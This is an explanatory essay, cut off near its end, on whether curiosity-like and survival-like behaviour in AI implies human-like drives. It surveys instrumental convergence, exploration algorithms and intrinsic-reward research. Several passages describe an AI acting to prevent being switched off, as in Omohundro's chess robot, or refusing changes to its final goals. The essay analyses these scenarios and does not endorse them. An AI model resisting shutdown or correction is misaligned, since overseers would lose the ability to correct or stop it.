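# Same behaviour, different drives: what human curiosity and survival instinct do and do not tell us about AI motives

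## The claim: a useful behaviour does not reveal the drive behind it

People who try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave often start from human psychology. Humans investigate what they do not understand largely because they are curious, and they avoid cliffs and fast traffic partly because they are afraid. An AI system that achieves anything difficult will also have to learn things and keep operating. It is easy to conclude from this that an AI will be curious because it must learn, and that it will have a survival instinct because it must survive.

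Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks neither conclusion follows. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023), he says he regularly hears such reasoning from economists, longevity researchers and technologists. He answers that an effective AI needs the results that curiosity and fear produce in humans, but that a mind can get those results in other ways.

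This can matter because some of the people Soares has in mind go on to argue that a curious AI would keep humans around, since there is so much to find out about them. Soares also rejects that conclusion, because keeping humans around is not an efficient way to satisfy curiosity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares list several similar arguments in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Empathy, a sense of beauty and a sense of fairness are each useful in human life, so some people argue that any sufficiently intelligent machine would have them, and that building one would turn out well. If we can't infer a human motive from its usefulness in the case of curiosity, these arguments need a new defence too.

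### Functions, goals and policies

The function of a behaviour is what it achieves for the system that shows it. The mechanism is the internal process that produces it. A drive is an internal state that pushes a system towards a kind of action or outcome without the system first working out what the action is useful for. Hunger, for example, gets people to eat whether or not they know anything about nutrition. A drive can be the mechanism behind a behaviour, but so can a plan, a trained habit or imitation.

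A terminal goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. Opening a car door, for example, is almost always instrumental, because people do it to get in or out. The same goal can be terminal for one agent and instrumental for another. One may want to survive for its own sake, and another only to finish a job. If survival stops being useful for anything else, only the first agent still has a reason to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that survival is usually among humans' terminal goals, which he calls "final" goals.

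An AI system's policy is the rule, learned or built in, that it uses to choose an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when a numerical reward follows them. The reward depends on what the system does, so two policies that act the same way in training get the same reward, even if one contains a plan and the other something closer to an urge. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, mostly written by people, and usually train further to act as an assistant or agent.

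### Three things called curiosity

Soares distinguishes three things called curiosity. It can be something people value for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun. It can be an evolved drive that produced certain adaptive behaviours in our ancestors. It can also be a set of behaviours that help, in certain contexts, with figuring out the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until an explanation turns up.

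A child who takes a clock apart has the value, the drive and the behaviour together, which is probably why we call all three "curiosity". In adults, they don't always occur together. Someone who reads celebrity gossip late into the night and wishes he didn't has the drive without the value. An auditor who finds a set of accounts dull but follows up every discrepancy because it is her job shows the behaviour with little of the drive or the value.

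Soares calls the step from the behaviour to the value invalid. Most people would accept his premise that an AI with difficult aims has to do many of the things curious people do: notice where its expectations fail, attend to those places, and build theories that it can use. But that premise is only about what the system does, and it doesn't follow that the system will value discovery for its own sake. One possible system that does all this for some other reason is enough of a counterexample, and the bored auditor is close to being one. An AI could estimate how much better its decisions would turn out if it learned a fact first (decision theorists call this the value of information) and investigate whenever the expected improvement outweighed the time and resources required. On survival, Soares borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're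 dead. A robot with nothing resembling a fear of trucks could work that out and discard any plan in which it walks in front of one.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the opposite view gets much of its appeal from a false choice between a mind that delights in discovery and one that takes no interest in the unknown. If those were the only options, a capable mind would have to delight in discovery. They also point out that human curiosity includes more than an impulse to investigate. People enjoy following the impulse, approve of enjoying it, and feel some kinship with a raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container in the trash. Each of these takes extra machinery in the brain, and a mind could find things out without any of it. They compare this to chess, where a player can protect pawns well without a separate urge to do so, and likely plays better without one.

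Soares does not predict that an AI will reason its way to survival as the coffee robot does, and he does not rule out that it will develop something vaguely like a human drive. Even then, he thinks, a process analogous to an emotion might affect the system's choices quite differently than an emotion does in a human. He expects useful AI systems to pursue goals in some very general sense, and he disagrees with people who find it anthropomorphic to credit a machine with any objective. He doubts only that these systems will pursue their goals through human-style feelings.

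### What "the same" can mean

One reader of Soares's post commented that it seemed to recreate an older idea from the study of vision. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions define addition. The middle level is how the device does the computation, including how it represents numbers (Arabic numerals, binary) and which algorithm it uses, such as adding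 from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be running the same algorithm as the register on very different hardware. Marr describes the levels as only loosely coupled, so an answer at one level leaves many options at the next.

Curiosity fits Marr's scheme reasonably well. The top level is the job, which is to find out facts that improve later decisions. The middle level is how the job gets done, which could be through a drive, a calculation or a trained habit. The bottom level is the hardware, such as neurons or chips. The dispute about AI motives is mostly about the middle level, so the fact that computers run on silicon does little to settle it either way. The scheme fits curiosity as a value less well, because Marr was writing about tasks such as recovering shape from an image, and his levels have no obvious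 place for caring about something for its own sake.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the middle level a sharper test, which Dawson (2013) explains in *Mind Body World*. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same response to every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. Infinitely many algorithms can produce any given mapping from inputs to responses, so weak equivalence does not guarantee strong equivalence.

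Dawson's examples are two early conversation programs. PARRY imitated a paranoid patient and kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust, which shaped its replies. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with human patients, and did no better than chance at telling the program from the patients. ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and put fragments of the user's own sentences into templates, yet some users were very hard to convince that it was not human. Apparent fear in a transcript can therefore come from a stored number labelled "fear", and apparent understanding from templates, in programs that have little in common with the people they resemble.

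Researchers can sometimes establish more than weak equivalence, but only with evidence beyond final answers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked a person to think aloud while solving a puzzle in which letters stand for digits (DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT). The person took twenty minutes and 2,186 words to solve it. From that record, Newell and Simon wrote a program of 14 rules that accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the person's steps, including dead ends. The shared dead ends are much better evidence that the program and the person solve the puzzle alike than the shared solution, which would have been poor evidence on its own.

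Nobody can check two systems on every input, so in practice we can only call them equivalent over some range of situations. For example, one program might add by carrying, while another looks up sums in a table of all pairs of numbers below 100. No one could tell them apart on a small grocery bill, but the table has no entry for 100 + 1. Marr notes that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits.

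Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts what people choose in tasks outside its training better than models built for those tasks. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) count this as weak equivalence at most, meaning that the model matches people's behaviour but not necessarily the process behind it. They cite tests in which a slight rewording changes what a task means to people but not to the model, and others in which Centaur often still matches people's choices after experimenters have removed the instructions or made them misleading. People rely on the instructions, so Centaur apparently predicts their choices in some other way. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the inference from human-level behaviour to human-like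 mechanism the "ascription fallacy". On one standard decision task, they found that other language models given only a description of the task could fit human behaviour about as well as Centaur.

A drive and a calculation can also produce the same behaviour. A curious person and a system that calculates what is worth knowing will both investigate a strange noise in the bathroom, but only the person is likely to waste an evening on a puzzle game. The claim is about useful behaviour because any mechanism that serves a system well will produce it, so seeing it does little to tell one mechanism from another. We would learn far more from an AI that kept exploring even when that set back everything else it was trying to do.

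### From "basic drives" to curiosity

The argument grew out of *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example, from a conference talk whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very low against that goal, and the robot will act to prevent it. Omohundro later condensed the argument into a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

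The derivation requires only a goal and enough foresight to see how being switched off would affect that goal, not fear. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explicitly describes the drives as instrumental subgoals. They share the name with human and animal drives because a system acts on them unless something contradicts them. The word can still confuse readers, and Omohundro's comparisons did not always help. For example, he said in the talk that the chess robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

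Bostrom adopted the underlying idea but objected to the word "drive", which he wrote suggests that an AI feels these goals as a tug that willpower may occasionally resist. Nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing one is an instrumental goal for many people with otherwise different aims. He set out two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals, including self-preservation and better knowledge, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If both are true, an agent could protect itself and study the world with great persistence without caring about either for its own sake. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity first among the values that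 no one should simply assume a superintelligence will share.

Soares's post argues from convergence that if nearly every goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself and to learn, we can infer very little from those behaviours about which goal, or what sort of motive, the system has. In the 2025 supplement, he and Yudkowsky also made a case for which mechanism a superintelligence would probably end up with.

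### A modest claim and a strong one

That last step moves from the behaviour to the drive behind it, a change that discussions of AI motives often overlook. The modest claim is that the behaviour does not imply a human-like drive, and the stronger one is that such a drive is unlikely.

The modest claim assumes only that more than one mechanism can produce the behaviour across the situations in question, which is hard to deny for curiosity and survival. It gives no reason to think that an AI lacks fear or curiosity, since the behaviour could still come from those drives. We can also still predict the behaviour without knowing the drive. Soares thinks it quite right to expect that a capable AI will avoid its own destruction, and objects only when people add that it will fear death.

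The strong claim is about what AI systems will actually be like, so it needs further premises, including one about how training selects among possible minds. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the enormous number of ways a mind could be effective, and put the odds of an AI following the human path very low. But the number of possibilities doesn't determine how likely each one is. There must be a vast number of ways to build a flying machine, yet most airliners look alike because their designers work under similar constraints. The strong claim therefore needs the premise that neither evolution-like pressures in training nor learning from human text favours human-like mechanisms. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can't supply this premise, since it only concerns which agents are possible. He also wrote in 2012 that a machine that values only calculating the decimals of pi would probably be technically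 easier to build than one with human values, but that is a separate judgement about engineering.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from efficiency. Human curiosity, they argue, evolved before modern science, and evolution has had no time to adjust it. Students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, though it is far more useful than stories about Thor. A mind that estimated the value of information directly could follow the useful questions and skip the puzzle games. This is plausible for a superintelligence, which is their subject. It is less obvious for a system with limited computing power and foresight, because a rough urge might take less computation. A reader raised a related objection under Soares's post: a superintelligence could behave curiously through planning alone, but a curiosity drive may be how a system becomes that capable in the first place.

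A further premise is that an AI that began with a curiosity drive would get rid of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it might well do so if it could, because any system with finite resources gets more of what it wants by using them well. That seems right if the system treats curiosity as a means, but the argument fails if it values discovery for its own sake. As Bostrom explains in another context, an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning when they imagine an AI that wants only titanium cubes and turns down the chance to become a happier AI that wants something else. By that logic, an AI that had come to love discovery would refuse to have the love removed, however inefficient it was. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they limit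 the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't already prefer the emotional way of doing things.

How bold the strong claim is also depends on how closely a drive must resemble ours to count as "human-like". It is fairly safe to predict that an AI will not have the exact human emotion, with its particular pleasures, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the significantly easier prediction. It is much bolder to predict that an AI will have no drive to explore at all. They consider pure calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence but do not guarantee it. They also grant that language models may end up with useful strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth knowing. Such instincts could be quite unlike human curiosity and still lead a system to investigate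 things whose expected usefulness would not justify the effort.

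## Ways to seek information, with and without curiosity

In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed the information-gap theory, a well-known account of human curiosity. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a draft paper on the philosopher Peter Carruthers's university website, quotes Loewenstein's claim that curiosity arises from "a discrepancy between what one knows and what one wishes to know".

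People are much more curious about some gaps in their knowledge than others. In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) reviews experiments in which people reported the most curiosity about trivia questions when they were about half sure of the answer, and less when they had no idea or felt certain. Infants similarly tend to look away from events that are too simple or too complex for them. This would make sense if curiosity directs attention to what someone is ready to learn next, which excludes both answers they already have and topics they know too little about.

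People and animals will also accept pain or give up rewards to satisfy curiosity. In an experiment by Hsee and Ruan (2016) that Nagel describes, people waited for four minutes in a room with a box of trick pens. A green sticker meant that the pen was harmless, a red one that it gave a mildly painful shock when clicked, and a yellow one that it might do either. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones, although knowing which yellow pens gave shocks was of no use to them. Monkeys give up juice for useless information about the outcomes of gambles, and give up more when the odds are close to 50-50 and the outcome is therefore most informative. Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty will cross an electrified floor to explore new territory.

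Curiosity probably feels like wanting because it shares brain circuitry with other wants. Lau and colleagues (2020) offered people the answer to a trivia question or the secret of a magic trick, and offered hungry people a snack. Both kinds of offer activated the same reward areas of the brain, and people accepted a greater risk of an electric shock when their curiosity or craving was stronger.

Philosophers disagree about what a curious creature wants. The traditional answer is knowledge. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* objects that a creature would then have to represent its own state of knowing. Whether even monkeys can do this is controversial, yet rats and pigeons seem curious. Carruthers earlier proposed that curiosity is a desire-like attitude towards a question. For example, a chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten the leader and can't predict the outcome. It enters a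 state with roughly the content "who will win", and looks up. This account requires less self-knowledge, but it doesn't easily explain why a rat's interest in a new maze fades gradually as it learns the layout, since a simple question seems to be either answered or not.

The draft therefore leaves out the question as well. It proposes that failing to recognise something produces a signal of ignorance, which directly activates movements such as approaching, sniffing and looking closer. The brain predicts the result of these movements, and the prospect seems attractive, either innately or because similar movements brought rewards before. The learning that follows is also rewarding, which strengthens the movements. Curiosity serves to bring knowledge, as hunger serves to bring nutrition, but a curious animal may feel only an urge to go and look.

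Nagel defends the traditional answer. She argues that an animal can want knowledge without a concept of it, because it can have an appetite for surprise. Animals learn by correcting their wrong predictions, so seeking surprises leads them to knowledge, and even a creature that cannot reflect on its own mind can be surprised. She also thinks an earlier version of Carruthers's view made curiosity too passive. Hungry rats returned to a cage with fresh bedding will explore the bedding before they touch food in plain sight, and a person can grow more curious about a sealed envelope that has looked the same for three days.

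So even for humans and animals, researchers disagree about the mechanism behind curious behaviour. They agree that learning is rewarding for the curious creature, but it need not be rewarding for a system that seeks information in another way.

### Calculating what a fact is worth

To calculate the value of information, a system needs a list of the ways the world might be, a probability for each, and the payoff of every action in each case. It then compares how well it expects to do if it gets the information before acting with how well it expects to do if it acts on its current beliefs.

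Suppose an agent has two levers. The known lever gives a reward of 5 on every pull. The unknown lever gives either 10 on every pull (with probability 0.3) or nothing on every pull (with probability 0.7), and one pull reveals which. The first pull of the unknown lever gives 3 on average, so an agent that considered only the next pull would never pull it.

Suppose the agent has N pulls left. If it stays with the known lever, it gets 5N. If it tries the unknown lever first, that pull brings 3 on average. After that it knows which lever is better and uses it for the remaining N − 1 pulls, which brings 10 a pull with probability 0.3 and 5 a pull with probability 0.7, or 6.5 on average. The total is

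3 + 6.5(N − 1) = 6.5N − 3.5.

With two pulls left, trying the unknown lever is worth 9.5 and staying with the known one is worth 10. With three left, the figures are 16 and 15, so the agent tries the unknown lever only if it has at least three pulls left. The first pull of the unknown lever is worth 2 less than a pull of the known one, but what the agent learns adds an average of 1.5 to every later pull, so it needs two later pulls to make up the loss. Waiting doesn't help, because each pull of delay leaves one fewer on which to use the answer.

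The calculation can lead to poor choices if the probabilities that go into it are wrong. An agent that puts the chance of a good lever at 0.05 instead of 0.3 won't try the lever with fewer than 20 pulls left, so it may never discover its mistake. The calculation can also become too large to carry out. With ten levers that each either pay or don't, ten pulls can produce about ten trillion different sequences of choices and results. Mathematical shortcuts can reduce that number in simple cases, but most real problems are far larger.

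Another worry is that some facts are useful in ways nobody could have foreseen. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who notices an odd-looking patch of dirt, pokes at it for no particular reason and discovers buried treasure. It seems no calculation would have led this person to dig. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could learn from past cases that looking into oddities is sometimes useful, even when it can't say how. It could then adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange noises but digging up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort, and refine that policy from the results.

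This reply seems right for an agent with a large record of past cases, which a superintelligence would presumably have. An agent without such a record needs another way to judge what is worth investigating. Evolution gave people that sense, which lends some support to the objection that a system may need a curiosity drive to become capable at all.

### Optimism and random draws

Agents can also explore sensibly without looking ahead at all. One method is to be optimistic about options they have rarely tried. The agent keeps two numbers for each option, the average payoff so far and the number of tries, and scores the option near the top of the range of values that the evidence still allows. It then takes the option with the highest score, which is called an upper confidence bound. In the version that Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, used to choose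 training tasks for a language model, the score of an option is

average payoff + √(2 × ln(total tries) ÷ tries of this option).

The added term is large for an option the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as the agent tries it more. If the optimism was justified, the agent has found a good option; otherwise, low payoffs reduce the option's score and the agent switches to another. By convention, the agent tries every option at least once before using the formula.

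In the lever example, this agent tries the unknown lever however few pulls remain, because the formula depends on the pulls it has already made, not on those it has left. On the last pull, this lowers its payoff by 2 on average. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that one pull is enough to learn what the lever gives. Suppose the agent has pulled each lever once and got nothing from the unknown one. If we scale the payoffs so that 10 counts as 1, it then pulls the known lever twice and returns to the other on its fifth pull. The formula is meant for levers with random payoffs, where a second try would make sense, but here that pull is wasted.

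The added term is hard to classify. It resembles a drive more than a plan because it pushes the agent towards untried options without any calculation of what trying them would be useful for. But the agent gets no reward for trying something new. The term only allows for the possibility that the agent's estimate of an option is too low.

Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, uses chance instead of optimism. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be. It draws one at random, in proportion to its probability, and takes the action that would be best if that possibility were true. Then it updates its probabilities with the result and draws again. The agent often tests options that have a fair chance of being the best and rarely tries ones that are almost certainly bad.

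In the lever example, the agent draws "the unknown lever is good" 30 percent of the time, and when it does, it pulls that lever. Like the optimistic agent, it ignores how many pulls are left. On its last pull, it still tries the unknown lever with probability 0.3, although it should pull the known lever. With a thousand pulls left, it should try the unknown lever at once, but on average it pulls the known lever a little over two times first.

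### Rewards for novelty and surprise

Designers can also make exploration pay in its own right. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general recipe, in which the agent receives

total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward,

where η is a weight that designers can lower as training goes on. The intrinsic reward might be the size of the error in the agent's prediction of what happens next. It might also be a bonus for taking an action in a given situation, which gets smaller each time the agent repeats it. Of the methods so far, this comes closest to human curiosity, because the agent gets a reward for something that normally accompanies learning, whether or not the task benefits.

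If the agent with the two levers also gets a one-off reward of 3 for trying something new, trying the unknown lever is worth 6.5N − 0.5, which is more than 5N for every N. On the last pull, it can expect 6 from the unknown lever (3 from the lever and 3 for novelty) and only 5 from the known one. So it pulls the unknown lever even though it can never use what it learns.

With three or more pulls left, this agent and the pure calculator do the same thing. They differ only when one or two pulls remain, so someone who watched them play only long games could not tell them apart. A smaller bonus would make them even harder to distinguish, because a bonus below 2 doesn't change the last pull. Even choosing the unknown lever on the last pull is weak evidence of a taste for novelty. It shows that the agent isn't a calculator with the right numbers, but the optimistic agent makes the same choice without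 any reward for novelty.

A well-known weakness of rewarding prediction errors is that an agent can get stuck watching noise. Nagel discusses an example by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent comes across a television that shows only static. The frames follow no pattern it could learn, so an agent rewarded for mispredicting the next frame can collect reward forever. People find static boring. Nagel suggests that it doesn't surprise us because we have no particular expectations about the next frame, but a program that scores itself on the gap between predicted and actual pixels still registers a large error on every frame. A permanently dark room is boring for the opposite reason, since it is completely predictable after the first moment. Schmidhuber proposes rewarding the agent for improving its predictions (or for describing what it has seen more compactly), because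 neither static nor darkness allows any lasting improvement.

Caron and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion between uncertainty that comes from ignorance, which more data will remove, and uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world, which more data won't. Either can cause prediction errors, so in a noisy environment the bonus may never fade. Because the bonus is part of what the agent is maximising, it can then permanently pull the agent away from its task.

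They favour a reward for information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. They prove that this reward falls to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain. In the lever example, the first pull of the unknown lever yields about 0.88 bits of information and every later pull yields none. Static yields no information to an agent that already recognises it as static. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the information is useful, so if its weight is high enough, the agent will make the pointless last pull too.

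Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, worked out what agents would do if they maximised such rewards perfectly. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the machine does not show this answer, but its display stays on and responds to the agent's button presses with digits and random colours, according to odds the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. Inspection therefore gives it everything it could learn by playing, plus the answer.

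An agent that maximises a reward for surprising observations chooses to play, because the colours never become predictable. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also plays, at least if it has 64 steps or more, as does one rewarded for how much its actions can influence what it observes next. An agent that maximises information gain inspects if it has a fixed number of steps or gives later rewards less weight. If it instead adds up all its information over an unlimited future, both modes give the same total of two bits, because even an agent that never inspects will be almost sure, after a long enough silence, that the alarm isn't going to ring.

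Rewards for changes in belief can also go wrong. In another of their examples, an agent can learn the results of four coin flips all at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. If the agent is rewarded for the total change in its probabilities, learning all four at once gives it a reward of 1.875. Learning three separately gives it 1 for each result, or 3 in total, so it gets more reward for learning less. A reward for information gain gets this case right, because the first option provides 4 bits and the second provides 3. Viteri and colleagues prove that this reward always gives a higher total to better exploration if there are finitely many ways the world might be and the agent gives each of them some probability.

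These results show what each reward favours in an agent that maximises it perfectly, and a trained system may fall well short of that. Still, people would call all of these agents curious, and some would spend their time watching random colours on a screen. Anyone who proposes to make an AI safe by making it curious would have to say which kind of curiosity they mean.

### Exploration learned from the task

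Nagel thinks curiosity is real and widespread in animals, but she accepts that reinforcement-learning agents without curiosity can pick up knowledge in passing and, in some environments, perform optimally. She argues that curious agents do far better in other environments. Several recent experiments have tried to produce exploration using only the task reward.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, retrained a three-billion-parameter language model to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier actions, observations and rewards. In the simplest task, the model chose among three levers, each with its own fixed probability of paying out. A new set of levers replaced the old one after 30 rounds on average. The training objective included the payouts but no bonus for trying anything new.

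On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is an oracle's performance, the model scored 0.70. Thompson sampling scored 0.61, and a simple rule that mostly takes the best-looking lever but sometimes picks one at random scored 0.50. Rentschler and Roberts weren't surprised by the win, because both rules are designed to do well in the long run and these games were short. When new levers arrived after every round, the model's score fell to 0.04. When the researchers cut its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units of input a language model reads) to 32, the score fell to −0.05. Neither score differs reliably from zero. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge without any reward for it, as long as tasks recur and the model can remember what happened.

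The two drops are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment measures exploration by the reward it brings. If the levers change after every pull, nothing the model learns on one pull helps with the next, so any strategy will score about zero whether it explores or not. Much the same is true if the model forgets its results almost immediately. The drops show that exploring no longer brought reward, but the model may still have been exploring.

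The designers also supplied much of the exploration. A program chose all the actions in the training data at random, so the model learned from a record that already covered all the levers and never had to discover the benefits of exploring by itself. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts also filled the model's memory with the results of random actions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system can learn an exploratory policy without a novelty reward, though it does little to show that a system with only the task reward would have learned one without this help.

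It isn't even clear which mechanism the model learned. When Rentschler and Roberts trained it on the immediate payout alone, it explored the levers about as well as before. Its exploration there therefore does not seem to depend on learning to give up some reward now for information that pays off later, which would be a trained counterpart of the value-of-information calculation. They suggest that the model's value estimates vary with what happens to be in its memory, much as Thompson sampling varies its choices by random draws, though they have no theoretical proof. In a second task, where the model had to cross a grid to a goal and avoid holes, ignoring the rewards of later rounds cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Counting later rewards thus seems to matter on the grid and hardly at all with the levers, in models with the same design.

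Tajwar and colleagues got a related result with text games. They had an eight-billion-parameter language model attempt tasks such as twenty questions, Wordle and Minesweeper many times, then trained it to prefer its quickest successes to its slower successes and failures. They then tested it on types of task left out of the training. The training raised its success rate from 42.25 to 62.25 percent on a task that gives the model 20 pulls to work out which of several levers is best, but training on other games barely helped with the code-breaking game Mastermind.

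The title of Tajwar and colleagues' paper calls the agent "curious", but they distinguish this from the curiosity of an agent with an intrinsic reward, which may pursue anything it could learn. Their agent learns to gather only the information that a task requires. Here too, some of the variety came from the designers, who generated the practice attempts at a setting that makes the model's output more random. The method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, because it can only reinforce good attempts that the model makes.

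A third approach changes how the agent is scored. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by the best of several tries instead of by its average result. In one example, exactly one of two levers gives a reward of 1. It is lever A with probability 0.75 and lever B with probability 0.25. With a single try, the best policy is always to choose A, for an expected reward of 0.75. With two tries, choosing A both times still gives 0.75, since the second try can't add anything. Choosing A with probability 0.75 on each try raises the expected best result to about 0.81. The best policy therefore varies its choices, even without a bonus for variety.

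In simple lever problems, this method did about as well as upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling. On Craftax, a large open-ended game, the agent reached 11.87 percent of the maximum reward. A standard algorithm reached 9.31 percent without bonuses, 9.62 percent with only a novelty bonus, and between 11.66 and 11.85 percent with a bonus for keeping its choices random.

All of these scores are low, and Nishimori and colleagues say that the agents' behaviour in the larger games looked more like random variation than a planned search for information. They also built the reason to vary into the scoring rule. As they point out, an agent with one try and the ordinary score has no reason to choose anything but the best-looking option. The experiment does show that, at least on this game, a designer can replace an explicit exploration bonus with a different definition of success without losing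 performance.

### Boredom

An agent can look for better options without ever getting bored. People often argue otherwise, as they do about curiosity, and say that a mind without boredom would repeat the same thing and miss everything better. In humans, boredom makes repetition unpleasant and novelty makes change pleasant, and together they stop us from settling too early. The underlying problem is how long to keep trying options before sticking with the best one so far, which decision theorists call the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. The calculator in the lever example solves a small version of this problem without boredom. It tries the unknown lever if enough pulls remain, then uses the better lever until the end, no matter how many times it has already pulled it.

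Yudkowsky and Soares give a more extravagant example in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*: a superintelligence that wants to consume tasty cheesecake but can't work out in advance which kind is tastiest. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one over a million years trying every plausible kind, without ever repeating itself, until any further improvement would be negligible. It would then switch all at once to turning the remaining galaxies into the best kind it had found. The AI would seem to love novelty above all else for the first million years and to be incapable of boredom afterwards, even though its preferences had stayed the same.

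The example assumes that the best cheesecake stays the best. In a changing world, settling permanently on one option is a mistake, and boredom can protect against it. Rats in a maze prefer the branch they didn't visit last, and Nagel notes that this helps a foraging animal, because the longer it stays away from a place, the more likely it is that food has appeared there. A calculating agent can take the same fact into account. Suppose someone resets the unknown lever every night with the same odds. A lever that paid nothing yesterday now has a 0.3 chance of paying 10, so the agent tries it again every morning, as long as it has at least three pulls that day. It does so only because it has updated a probability, though it may look tired of the known lever.

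Boredom and calculation lead to different behaviour once there is nothing left to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their cheesecake argument to an AI whose preferences don't already include a penalty for boredom. We can add such a penalty to the lever example by subtracting 6 whenever the agent pulls the same lever twice in a row. Suppose the unknown lever turns out to give 10. Pulling it again immediately is worth 4, while pulling the known lever is worth 5. The agent will therefore alternate between the two, although it already knows what both give. Without the penalty, it would pull the better lever every time.

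## Ways to stay in operation, with and without a wish to survive

Animals stay alive largely through mechanisms that involve no idea of death. Some of these mechanisms are simple enough to build into a machine that wants nothing.

### Reflexes and bodily regulation

Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before it hurts. Nerve endings in the skin send a signal to the spinal cord, where a few connecting cells pass it on to the muscles that bend the arm. The signal takes longer to reach the brain, so the hand is already moving when the pain arrives. The spinal cord can do this without the brain. People who have lost all feeling in their legs after a spinal injury often still pull a foot away when a doctor pricks the sole.

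The body also keeps its temperature, blood sugar and salt concentration within narrow limits, much as a thermostat does for a room. A sensor detects when one of these leaves its normal range and triggers a correction, such as sweating or the release of insulin. Some corrections require the whole animal to act, and these tend to come with an urge, such as thirst.

An urge can respond to something other than the danger it protects against. People die without oxygen, but the urge to breathe comes mostly from a build-up of carbon dioxide. Swimmers who breathe fast and deeply before a dive get rid of carbon dioxide without storing much extra oxygen, so they can faint underwater before they feel a strong need to come up. A diver who calculated how much oxygen was left would surface in time, but on an ordinary dive would look no different from one who relied on the urge to breathe.

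### Two meanings of fear

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, known for his work on how rats learn to respond to threats, argues that people use the word "fear" for both a set of brain circuits and a feeling. The circuits, in which a region called the amygdala plays a central part, detect a threat and make the animal freeze or flee while its heart rate and stress hormones rise. The feeling is the conscious experience of being in danger, and LeDoux thinks it depends on other parts of the brain, which interpret what is happening.

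When people are shown a threatening picture too briefly to notice it, their amygdala can respond and their palms can sweat, although they report no fear. People also seem able to feel fear without the amygdala. A rare disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M. She showed no fear of snakes or haunted houses, but she panicked when researchers had her inhale air high in carbon dioxide.

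Some neuroscientists reject LeDoux's division and think the same circuits produce both the behaviour and the feeling. If LeDoux is right, a machine could have the circuits without the feeling. A warehouse robot that stops whenever a sensor detects an approaching forklift has a very simple defensive circuit, and few people would say it is afraid.

Neither kind of fear is a wish to survive. A rat that freezes at the smell of a cat doesn't need to know that cats kill rats, and many people are afraid of harmless spiders but not of cigarettes. Conversely, someone who wants to keep living for its own sake may calmly take a pill every morning to stay alive.

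### Survival as part of a plan

A planner such as the coffee-fetching robot can avoid destruction without reflexes or fear. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, stresses that such a planner has a reason to protect itself only if staying active helps with its goal.

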